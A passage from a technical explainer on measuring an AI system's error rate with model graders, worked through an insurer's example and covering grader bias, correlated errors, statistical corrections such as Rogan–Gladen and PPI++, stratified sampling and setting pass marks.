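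Suppose the insurer's grader misses 20% of other models' errors but 30% of its own. If the insurer also used that model to answer customers, the reported error rate would fall from 9.3% to 8.7% with no change in the true rate.

A grader may prefer its own wrong answer because it misreads a hard question the same way when answering and when marking, not because it favours its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a grader prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly capable model's wrong answer. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that frontier graders gave models from their own families lower failure rates. The insurer still has reason to use a different model as grader, because a repeated misreading hides errors just as favouritism does.

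### Marking work the grader cannot do

A grader without a reference answer must be able to solve the problem itself. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 graders on JudgeBench, which requires identifying the objectively correct answer in areas such as mathematics and coding. The graders' agreement with the correct labels ranged from 64% to 96%. On MT-Bench, which records which chat answers people prefer, the range was only 79% to 85%. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 both scored about 84% on MT-Bench, but 66% and 81% respectively on JudgeBench. Matching people's preferences is therefore weak evidence that a grader can check a claims calculation.

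A grader can correctly explain what is wrong with an answer and still score it too high. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), graders gave too much credit to mathematics solutions that followed a plausible path or reached the right result, in some cases even when they named the student's key error.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the guide

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models the same grading instructions in five wordings. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. Kappa was 0.89 when they repeated the same wording. Across wordings, it fell to 0.69 for whether an answer followed from its source, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and between 0.26 and 0.39 for vaguer qualities such as whether a reply was interesting. For people given the rewordings, kappa was 0.80.

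The effect of rewording a grader's prompt also depends on the type of verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 graders and isolated this effect by subtracting each grader's disagreement with itself on identical prompts. Rewording reduced agreement roughly three times as much when graders rated summaries from 1 to 5 as it did on the next most sensitive task. All the other tasks had only two possible answers.

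These results can be consistent with Messing's finding that the prompt's wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in an overall score, because verdicts on single answers can change in both directions and leave the total almost the same. The insurer may get a stable monthly error rate from a grader whose list of wrong answers changes with the prompt's wording. Such a list would be a poor guide to which customers need a correction.

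### Why asking again or asking other models helps little

If the insurer asked its grader about each answer ten times and took the majority verdict, it would remove mistakes that the grader makes at random. It would keep those that the grader makes every time. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how common these are. They had seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether answers matched a reference, ten times each. The number of independent verdicts that N repeats are worth is:

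effective number of verdicts = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer, within a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. On the main test set, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. With a ρ of 0.8, ten repeats are equivalent to 1.22 independent verdicts, and even unlimited repeats are equivalent to only 1.25.

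In the researchers' simulations, a single verdict was right about 86% of the time. The majority verdict from ten repeats was right 99.6% of the time if the repeats were independent, but it was no more accurate than a single verdict if the correlation between repeats was 0.9.

Correlated repeats also distort the results of statistical models that estimate a grader's error rates without human labels. The usual model treats the number of "right" verdicts on each answer as a binomial count, as if each verdict were an independent coin toss, so it counts consistency as evidence of accuracy. In 42 tests, its 95% intervals for how often the grader accepted wrong answers never contained the true figure. Zhang and Martinez's beta-binomial model instead gives each answer its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, and estimates the correlation along with the error rates. Its intervals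 contained the true figure in about 90% of tests on the main set. But even for graders with a J above 0.8, its estimates of the share of right answers were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the insurer's error rate.

Using different models as graders helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Suppose the insurer had three graders, each of which caught 80% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of right answers. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would catch 90% of errors and wrongly flag 0.7% of right answers. The estimated error rate would then be 5.8%, almost exactly the true figure. If all three made the same mistakes, the estimate would still be 9.3%.

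Leading models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known labels. Each model was 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine graders from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes when judging whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single grader matched or beat the panel, and more sophisticated methods of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy.

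Panels can still reduce faults that their members don't share. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families favoured its members' own outputs less than the individual graders did. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five small open models to six frontier ones. This raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below that of the three frontier models alone.

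### Documents and house rules the grader has never seen

In the 400 coverage disputes that depend on whether storm-driven rain counts as a flood, a grader without the staff's rule will probably interpret the policy as the system does and mark all 400 answers right. With the other answers as before, the measured error rate is 9.2% whether the true rate is 5.7% or 7.7%. Another general-purpose model would probably make the same mistake, because none could have learned the rule in training.

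The insurer can put the rule in the guide, but the grader may not apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for grading medical conversations and left the conversations and answers unchanged. A grader that followed the criteria should have reversed every verdict, but one model did so in only 16.8% of pairs and another in 32.2%. A language model had written the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. The insurer can run the same test by having the grader judge the same answers under the flood rule and then under the opposite rule. If the verdicts don't change, the grader isn't using the rule.

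A grader that agrees with the people a vendor tested it against may not agree with the insurer's staff. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from experts and from crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers.

A grader's agreement with human reviewers can also depend on whether people or models wrote the answers. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal cases, the grader's scores for whether the result was correct correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on solutions written by models. An insurer that tested its grader on old letters from staff could therefore overestimate how well the grader marks the system's answers.

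### Reducing grader errors at the source

A grader with a reference answer can compare answers instead of solving the problem itself. Zhang and Martinez cite a drop of 5 to 18 percentage points in accuracy when graders have no reference. In their own tests on a harder set of questions, all seven models had a J of zero or less without the reference, meaning they were no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models were small, and most had extended reasoning switched off, so a frontier model would probably lose less accuracy.

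Before launch, the insurer has reference answers for the past questions its staff answered. For new questions, it can give the grader the relevant policy clause, which takes less work than writing an answer. Staff should check that the reference answers and clauses are correct and up to date.

Narrow yes-or-no criteria also help. The insurer can ask the grader whether an answer states the claims deadline and whether it names the correct excess, rather than whether the answer is good. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote criteria of this kind for professional tasks. Two of the three model graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.59. Broad criteria seem to help less. Ansari and colleagues' graders favoured their own answers almost equally whether they were given five general criteria, such as accuracy and clinical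 utility, or none.

Splitting a verdict into many criteria can make the grader reject more correct answers, because each criterion adds another chance of a false alarm. If an answer must pass ten criteria and the grader wrongly fails each one 1% of the time, it will reject up to 10% of correct answers. The insurer should include only criteria whose failure would make an answer wrong.

Keeping the grader's interpretation of the guide consistent also helps. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts a guide into a locked scoring specification and then adjusts the scores statistically. The results stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or reworded the guide. Subasic and colleagues instead combined verdicts from several differently worded prompts. Their full method cost five times as much as a single prompt. A selective version cost about twice as much as a single prompt and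 achieved 86% of the full method's improvement in consistency.

A program may be better than any model at grading answers it can check. Pombal and colleagues' graders gave the right verdict on only 81% to 91% of simple formatting instructions that a program could check exactly. But programs fail when a right answer can be written in many ways. Zhang and Martinez cite a rule-based checker that was 67% accurate on mathematical answers, mainly because it rejected correct ones written differently from the reference. The insurer could let a program approve claims calculations that match the expected amount and send the mismatches to the grader or to staff.

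If these checks made the verdicts on all 5,000 claims calculations correct, the reported error rate for the whole workload would fall from 9.3% to 8.4%, still 2.7 points above the true rate. The remaining excess comes from routine questions, where the grader misses 48 errors but rejects 588 right answers. Reference answers and narrower criteria would therefore improve the estimate most for these questions, even though they have the lowest true error rate.

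## Correcting a model grader with a small set of human labels

The insurer's grader marks 9.3% of the month's answers as wrong, but only 5.7% are. The insurer can correct the reported figure if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. It measures this on a calibration set, which consists of answers that both people and the grader have marked. Every correction of this kind treats the human labels as the truth, so any mistakes in those labels affect the corrected figure.

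### Working back to the true error rate

The reported error rate equals the false-alarm rate plus J times the true error rate. Turning this around gives:

true error rate = (reported error rate − false-alarm rate) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The insurer's grader has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a J of 0.75, and its reported rate before rounding is 9.275%:

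(9.275% − 5%) / 0.75 = 5.7%

But the insurer only has estimates of the grader's two rates. If its estimate of the false-alarm rate from the calibration set is 7%, J falls to 0.73 and the corrected error rate is 3.1%, which leaves out more than 500 wrong answers. An estimate of 10% would give an impossible error rate of −1%. A two-point mistake in the detection rate does little harm. Estimating it at 78% instead of 80% gives a corrected error rate of 5.9%. The false-alarm rate again matters more because most answers are right.

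A false-alarm estimate of 7% is plausible. A random calibration set of 400 answers would contain about 377 correct ones, and roughly one such set in 25 would give an estimate of 7% or more.

### An interval that allows for the calibration set

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. They describe a grader by how it treats right answers. Their "sensitivity" is therefore the share of right answers that the grader accepts, or one minus the false-alarm rate, and their "specificity" is the detection rate. In error terms, the variance of the corrected rate is:

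variance = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/(right answers in calibration set) + p² × D(1 − D)/(wrong answers in calibration set)] / J²

R is the reported error rate, n the number of answers graded, p the true error rate, F the false-alarm rate and D the detection rate. Because the insurer's grader marks all 20,000 answers, the first term is tiny, and an interval based on it alone would run from about 5.2% to 6.2%. An interval based on all three terms, with 400 random calibration cases, runs from about 2.7% to 8.7%. The published interval also adds a few imaginary cases to each count, which makes it more reliable for small calibration sets.

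Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration cases. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the grader's two kinds of mistake canceled out.

In one of their examples, about 200 calibration cases are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but that example is extreme. The grader marks 70% of answers wrong, so the corrected error rate is (70% − 10%) / 0.6 = 100%, and the formula discards the half of the interval above 100%. If the same grader marked 30% of answers wrong, the corrected rate would be 33%, and 200 cases split evenly between right and wrong answers would give an interval about 17 points wide.

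An even split is often wasteful, so the researchers propose choosing the calibration cases adaptively. The evaluator starts with a small pilot, such as ten right and ten wrong answers, uses it to estimate the grader's two rates, and then sets the rest of the calibration set by this approximation:

wrong cases / right cases = (share graded wrong / share graded right) × √((1 − detection rate) / false-alarm rate)

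For the insurer, the ratio is about 0.2, or 68 wrong and 332 right answers out of 400. This gives a standard error of 1.55 points, compared with 1.95 for an even split. But nobody knows which answers are wrong until people label them. The insurer would have to label about 1,200 random answers to find 68 wrong ones, and those labels would already give a good direct estimate of the error rate. It could take wrong answers from an old collection of failures instead, but only if the grader catches those about as often as it catches this month's errors. A random sample of 400, with about 23 wrong answers, also gives a standard error of 1.55 points.

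### When the correction is worse than no grader

If the insurer ignored its grader and counted the errors in 400 randomly chosen answers, the standard error would be 1.16 points. The corrected grader's standard error is higher, at 1.55 points, even though it graded all 20,000 answers. This is because the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the grader's mistakes and doesn't use the number of labelled answers that were wrong.

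Lee and colleagues worked out how good a grader has to be for their correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone. A grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate if half of a system's answers are wrong, and more than about 95% accurate at the insurer's error rate of 5.7%. If the insurer's grader kept its detection rate of 80%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 2.5%.

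They also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. None was good enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. So whether a grader is worth correcting depends on the task as well as the model.

### Adjusting the human estimate instead

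Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust for an unlucky sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. For an error rate, the estimate is:

estimated error rate = human error rate on labelled answers + (grader's error rate on all answers − grader's error rate on labelled answers)

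Here is one possible result from 400 randomly chosen answers.

| | Grader: wrong | Grader: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: wrong | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| People: right | 23 | 350 | 373 |
| Total | 45 | 355 | 400 |

People found 27 errors, or 6.75%. The grader marked 45 of these answers wrong, or 11.25%, compared with 9.275% of the whole month's answers. The sample therefore seems to contain more bad-looking answers than it should, and the formula lowers the estimate:

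6.75% + (9.275% − 11.25%) = 4.8%

The adjustment averages zero over many samples, however bad the grader is, because the labelled answers are chosen at random. A poor grader therefore can't bias the estimate, but it can make the estimate less precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when far more answers have predictions than labels, the width of the interval depends mainly on how much the gap between prediction and truth varies. For the insurer, the standard error is 1.20 points, slightly worse than the 1.16 from human labels alone, because the grader's many false alarms add noise.

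A later version, PPI++, fixes this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, explain how to choose it. With a large pool of graded answers, the best weight is approximately:

λ = covariance of human and grader verdicts / variance of grader verdicts

λ is the slope of the straight line that best predicts a person's verdict from the grader's. If the grader's verdict does not help predict the person's, λ is 0 and the correction does not change the human estimate. In the insurer's sample, λ is about 0.47, so the estimate is 6.75% − 0.47 × 1.975% = 5.8%.

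When a grader only answers right or wrong, there is an easier way to get the same number. People agreed with 22 of the 45 "wrong" verdicts they checked, or 48.9%, and found errors in 5 of the 355 passed answers they checked, or 1.4%. Applying those two shares to the 1,855 answers the grader marked wrong this month and the 18,145 it passed gives about 1,162 errors, an error rate of 5.8%.

The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 4.1% from the same table, because the table has more false alarms than usual (23 among 373 right answers). Another sample might favour a different method, but PPI++ has the smallest typical error of the three corrections. Its standard error is 0.93 points. To match that with human labels alone, the insurer would need about 620 random ones.

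### Letting the weight vary across the workload

A single weight assumes that the grader is equally informative everywhere. The stratified version from Fisch and colleagues calculates a separate PPI++ estimate in each stratum and adds the estimates up by the strata's shares of the workload:

estimated error rate = sum over strata of W × [human error rate + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on labelled answers)]

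Every rate inside the brackets is for that stratum alone. Even if the insurer's grader has the same detection and false-alarm rates on all four kinds of question, the best weight λ differs between them. It is about 0.24 for routine questions, where most of the grader's "wrong" verdicts are false alarms, and about 0.79 for scanned and foreign-language documents, where most are correct. The table compares the methods when the insurer has 400 labels.

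| Method | Standard error | Random human labels needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.16 points | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.55 points | 224 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.20 points | 375 |
| PPI++ | 0.93 points | 624 |
| PPI++ within each kind of question | 0.85 points | 746 |

Fisch and colleagues divided each dataset into ten strata by the grader's score, since a grader may be reliable when its score clearly indicates an error and unreliable when its score is in the middle of the range. On Seahorse, a collection of summaries in several languages, they estimated how often one model's summaries were fully supported by the source. With 300 human ratings, their method gave an interval about as narrow as 600 ratings would have given without a grader. That result also depended on collecting more of the ratings from strata where the grader's confidence suggested more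 variation.

Score bands require a grader that returns a probability or a score finer than right or wrong. If the strata are just "marked wrong" and "marked right", the share of answers the grader marks wrong is 100% in the first and 0% in the second, for both labelled and unlabelled answers. The adjustment is then always zero, and the estimate within each stratum depends only on the human labels.

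All these intervals rely on large-sample approximations, as Fisch and colleagues note about their own. The approximations are least accurate when a stratum contains few errors.

### Reusing a calibration set

Human labels are expensive, so the insurer will want to reuse March's calibration set in April, or use one system's labels to correct the grader's verdicts on another. Researchers disagree about how safe this is.

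Suppose the system's true error rate rises to 10% in April, while the grader's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The grader now reports 12.5%. If March's labels had measured everything perfectly, the Rogan–Gladen formula would still give the right answer, (12.5% − 5%) / 0.75 = 10%. Ordinary prediction-powered inference would give 8.9%, because it subtracts March's gap between the reported and true rates. PPI++ would give 7.2%, because it relies on the share of answers the grader marks wrong that really are wrong, and that share rises when errors become more common.

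Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They held the tested system's accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. They assume that the grader's chance of a mistake depends on whether the answer is right and on nothing else that differs between the two sets. They defend this assumption by noting that evaluators usually use the same grader and prompt for both. They accept that the length or style of answers could break it, and suggest measuring the grader's error rates separately for, say, short and long answers.

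Using one calibration set for two systems can reverse their ranking, as Fiedler's MMLU-Pro test shows. In biology, both graders had a much lower J on Gemma 3 12B's answers than on Qwen 2.5 7B's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but most methods ranked it below Qwen 2.5.

| Estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5, in points (95% interval) | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
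|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Correcting the verdicts with shared labels made the comparison worse than using the raw verdicts, and the resulting intervals excluded the true answer. Separate labels removed this false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. With the same number of labels as the shared correction, PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead.

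The reason is that the correction divides by J. When two systems share a calibration set, their corrected difference is their reported difference divided by J, so any part of the difference caused by the grader's bias grows too. In the earlier example, where the grader was more lenient with the rival, the reported rates were 8.5% for the rival and 9.3% for the current system. If the insurer corrects both using the grader's rates for the current system, it gets 4.7% and 5.7%, which widens the rival's false lead.

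Fiedler recommends measuring J on each system's answers before sharing labels, but this check can miss a problem. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference in J between them included zero with both graders. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included the true difference. The tested models were small and the graders were often poor, so a leading grader might treat different systems more evenly. The insurer could find out only by labelling some of each system's answers, which would take much of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

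The two papers are compatible because Lee and colleagues show what follows if the grader's rates stay constant, while Fiedler shows that they may not. The rates can also change over time for a single system. If April has more disputes like the storm-rain ones, which the grader misreads in the same way as the system, the grader's detection rate will fall, and March's labels can't show the drop.

Changing the grader is a safer reason to reuse human labels. The human verdicts on the system's answers don't depend on which model grades them, so the insurer can run a new grader on the old labelled answers and measure its rates without having people label them again.

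### Limiting the grader's plausible error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction goes badly wrong when a small calibration set gives an unlucky estimate of the grader's rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this risk by estimating the true error rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together. They use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the three rates that make the observed verdicts most probable, and apply it to both the labelled answers and the much larger set that only the grader has marked. With large samples and no further restrictions, this method is as precise as PPI++.

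The researchers then restrict the search to the middle 75% of a Beta distribution for each of the grader's rates. They calculate these distributions from the labelled answers, in the same way as for the Bayesian interval for an error rate. With 22 of 27 errors caught and 23 false alarms among 373 right answers, the insurer would limit the detection rate to about 71–88% and the false-alarm rate to about 5–8%. The limits tighten as the number of labels grows.

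In a test on toxic online comments, the restricted search cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. In a test that estimated how often a model's replies were unsafe, the reduction was also about 9%. Applying the method separately in bands of grader confidence raised the largest reductions in the two tests to about 23% and over 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

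The method reduces random error but can introduce some bias. If a limit excludes the true rate, the estimate stays biased no matter how many answers the grader marks. Shen and colleagues prove this for limits fixed at a single value and show that, when failures are rare, a wrong false-alarm rate causes most of the bias. Their proofs don't cover the version they recommend, which uses the same labels to set the limits and to estimate the error rate. Reducing squared error by 9% has about the same effect as adding 10% more labels, or 40 for the insurer, so the method is hard to justify unless somebody has already written the software.

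### How much correction adds to a good sample

The insurer can also use the grader to choose which answers people should check. It divides all 20,000 answers into bands by the grader's score, then draws a random sample from each band in proportion to the band's size (proportional stratified sampling). The final calculation doesn't use the grader's scores, so the insurer doesn't have to estimate a detection rate or λ.

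Liu and colleagues tested how much a correction adds to this design. They used datasets in which people had already judged every answer, hid the labels, and revealed only those each method selected. The datasets covered 19 question-answering systems and eight combinations of a human-preference target and a grader. In the main tests, each method could use labels for up to a quarter of the answers.

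Using ten score bands substantially reduced the mean squared error, even without a correction. Without the bands, the error was 7% to 62% higher in the preference tests and at least twice as high for more than half of the question-answering systems. Adding a linear correction to the bands reduced the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%, even with the best possible fixed weights, which were calculated from a complete set of human labels that no real evaluator would have. More flexible, curved corrections did no better in the preference tests.

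This is because the bands and the correction use the same information. Without the bands, a linear correction reduced the squared error in the preference tests by about 5% to 38%. For example, if the insurer samples the answers its yes-or-no grader passed and those it marked wrong in proportion to their numbers, the standard error is 0.93 points, the same as for PPI++ on a simple random sample.

Using more bands can increase the error when there are few labels. In one preference test with 100 labels, dividing each of four groups of tasks into ten bands produced 40 strata, 30 of which had just two labels each. Using five bands per group gave a lower error.

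Unequal sampling could help more than correction. Proportional sampling gives the insurer about 37 answers that the grader marked wrong and 363 that it passed. Labeling 126 and 274 of them instead would reduce the standard error from 0.93 to 0.74 points. But this is Neyman allocation, so it carries the risk described earlier that trusting the grader's passes too much could make the estimate less precise than human labels alone.

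### Better estimates, worse choices

A method that estimates each system's score more precisely can still be worse at choosing between systems. The score-based allocation that Liu and colleagues tested gave more precise estimates than proportional sampling for most of the question-answering systems. But with 250 labels per system, it identified the best system in 97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling.

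When people mark both systems on the same questions, some error cancels out, as in a paired comparison. Unequal sampling made the samples less alike, so less error cancelled out. For the two closest rivals to the best system, the main problem was that their own estimates, or the best system's, had become less precise.

Confidence intervals can fail in a similar way. Some methods use a pilot set of labels to find where human verdicts vary most, then collect the remaining labels there. When Liu and colleagues pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Averaging the pilot's plan with one based on the grader's scores gave more precise estimates than the score-based plan alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but the intervals still contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. In the preference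 tests, averaging the two plans improved the estimate in only one of eight cases.

Bias from reusing the pilot labels explains part of the shortfall. But an unbiased way of combining the labels also gave intervals that contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time. Its variance estimates were right on average, but a few very large ones pulled up that average, and the typical estimate was 55% to 75% of the true variance. Most intervals were therefore too narrow. The same could happen with the insurer's passed answers, since 363 of them would contain only four or five errors. Combining the strata with random draws from their Beta distributions is safer for the insurer than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.

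### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how informative the grader is and whether it can mark the answers before people do.

If the grader's verdicts correlate only weakly with people's, the insurer should use human labels alone. PPI++ and proportional sampling by verdict both reduce the variance by a fraction roughly equal to the square of that correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, 400 human labels combined with the grader's verdicts give the same precision as about 440 human labels alone, which hardly justifies running a grader. At the insurer's correlation of 0.6, they give the same precision as about 620. Human labels alone are also the better choice when there are so few that each stratum would get only two or three.

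If a useful grader can run first, the best starting point is a score-stratified sample, as Liu and colleagues recommend. The insurer would divide the answers to each of its four kinds of question into those the grader marked wrong and those it passed, then label a random sample from each of the eight groups in proportion to its size. The standard error would be about 0.85 points, the same as for the stratified version of PPI++. A bad grader could waste labels but would not bias the result. Before moving to unequal sampling or a fitted correction, the insurer should test the new method on past answers that people have fully marked, and judge it by how well it makes the choice or estimates the interval the insurer needs.

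A corrected grader makes sense when the insurer can't choose which answers people label. If people have already marked a random sample of this month's answers from this system, PPI++ improves the estimate without any new labels. If there are no recent labels, only the Rogan–Gladen formula accounts for a change in the error rate. The insurer should rely on it only after checking that the grader's false-alarm rate has stayed within a fraction of a percentage point across several earlier batches of the same system's answers.

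## Running an in-house evaluation before and after launch

An in-house evaluation should end in a decision, such as whether the system may answer customers without a check by staff. The insurer has to set its standard before it sees any results, because people who want the launch to go ahead can usually find a reason why 8% is acceptable after all. It can work in this order:

1. Write down the decision, who will make it and what happens if the system fails.
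2. Set the pass mark, the highest error rate the insurer will accept, and a separate limit for severe errors.
3. Write the marking guide and try it out on early answers.
4. Freeze the whole system: the model version, the instructions, the document search, the policy documents, the connected tools and settings such as temperature.
5. Draw a random sample of cases, run the frozen system on them and have people mark the answers.
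6. Calculate the error rate and its confidence interval.
7. Compare the upper end of the interval with the pass mark and decide.

If someone improves the instructions between steps 5 and 7, the result describes a system that customers will never use.

### What NIST and OpenAI recommend

In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for designing in-house evaluations, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and took comments until October 6. According to NIST's announcement, an organization builds its own test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", in four stages. The assessment uses "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organization wants to measure.

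The risk consultant Larry Marks (2026) describes the stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*: the organization states its objectives, decides what to measure and how, takes the measurements, and interprets them for the decision at hand. Marks notes that the draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. The insurer would still have to choose its own tests and standard.

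OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) advises business leaders to form a small team of technical staff and subject experts, who collect dozens of example inputs with the outputs they want. The team then reads 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sorts the errors into types. It tests the system under realistic conditions, and the experts regularly audit any model used to grade outputs. After launch, the team samples the logs on a schedule and sends ambiguous or costly cases to experts.

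This is good advice for finding out how a system fails. But the guide has no method for setting a pass mark, no confidence intervals and no test set that the team keeps untouched until the end. OpenAI also recommends adding rare cases where errors would be serious, so a system's failure rate on that set is not its error rate on the organization's own workload.

OpenAI's developer documentation divides an evaluation into describing the task, running the test and analysing the results. According to the same documentation, OpenAI has scheduled its Evals platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, so an organization should keep its test cases, labels and marking guide in files it controls.

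### Setting the pass mark

The insurer's alternative to the system is its present staff, who also make mistakes. If the system's answers are cheaper, the insurer can accept somewhat more errors before it is worse off:

pass mark = staff error rate + (saving per answer / cost of an average error)

Suppose staff get 5% of questions wrong, the system saves $3 per answer, and an average error costs $150 in staff time, compensation and lost business. Each extra percentage point of errors costs $1.50 per answer, so the saving pays for two points and the pass mark is an error rate of 7% or lower. If an average error cost $1,500, the pass mark would be 5.2%. The cost of an error should include what customers lose, or the insurer could appear to save money by shifting its losses onto them.

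The insurer has to measure the staff error rate too, using the same marking guide and without telling the markers who wrote each answer. This estimate is also uncertain. If markers find 20 errors in 400 staff answers, the 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 7.6%, so the pass mark could be anywhere from 5.3% to 9.6%.

Staff and the system answer the same questions during shadow running, so the insurer can avoid this problem by calculating an interval for the difference between their error rates and requiring its upper end to be below two percentage points. The calculations below treat 7% as fixed.

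### Choosing which questions go to staff

The same reasoning applies to each kind of question. Suppose staff get 5% of scanned and foreign-language documents wrong, because they can phone the customer when a scan is illegible. The limit for the system is then 7%, but its error rate is 30%. In a sample of 100, it would typically make about 30 errors, which gives an interval from 22% to 40%. The whole interval is well above 7%, so the insurer doesn't need a large test to decide to send these documents to staff.

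The system then answers 19,000 questions a month and gets 840 wrong, or 4.4%. Staff get 50 of the other 1,000 wrong, so customers receive 890 wrong answers instead of 1,140.

Coverage disputes are harder to decide. If staff get 14% of them wrong, the system's limit is 16%. If the system's true error rate is 15%, it is within that limit, and sending all 2,000 disputes to staff would prevent only 20 errors while taking twice as much work as the scanned documents. A sample of 100 disputes can't show whether the system is within the limit, since 15 errors give an interval from 9% to 23%. The insurer could instead decide by how serious an error would be and have staff approve any answer that promises payment.

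The organization should use an early sample to choose which kinds of question to keep giving the system, then test it on fresh cases, because the system may have done well on those kinds in the first sample only by chance.

### How many answers the final test needs

If the insurer only required the measured error rate to be below 7%, a system with a true rate of exactly 7% would pass about half the time. Requiring the upper end of the 95% interval to be no higher than 7% cuts that chance to about one in 50. But under this stricter rule, a small test will also fail many good systems.

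The table shows how this works for simple random samples with the Wilson interval.

| Answers checked | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing with a true error rate of 4.4% | Chance of passing with a true error rate of 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 22% | 6% |
| 400 | 17 | 50% | 12% |
| 800 | 41 | 85% | 27% |
| 1,600 | 91 | 99% | 52% |

The insurer's system has a true error rate below the pass mark whether or not staff take over the scanned documents. If staff take them over, the system has an even chance of passing with 400 test answers and an 85% chance with 800. Otherwise, its chance is little better than even with 1,600 answers, so narrowing what the system handles improves its chance of passing more than doubling the test does.

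Severe errors need their own limit. To keep the 95% upper bound on their rate below 1%, the insurer can allow at most three severe errors in 800 answers. A system that makes severe errors in 0.2% of its answers would meet this limit 92% of the time. But a 1% rate would still mean 190 severe errors a month, and with a test of this size, the insurer can't set a much stricter limit without failing most good systems. Having staff approve promised payments would protect customers better than a stricter limit.

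### Testing the system together with its reviewers

Some organizations have staff read and approve the system's drafts. The error rate that matters is then the rate in what customers receive:

final error rate = draft error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss + draft accuracy × share of right drafts that reviewers spoil

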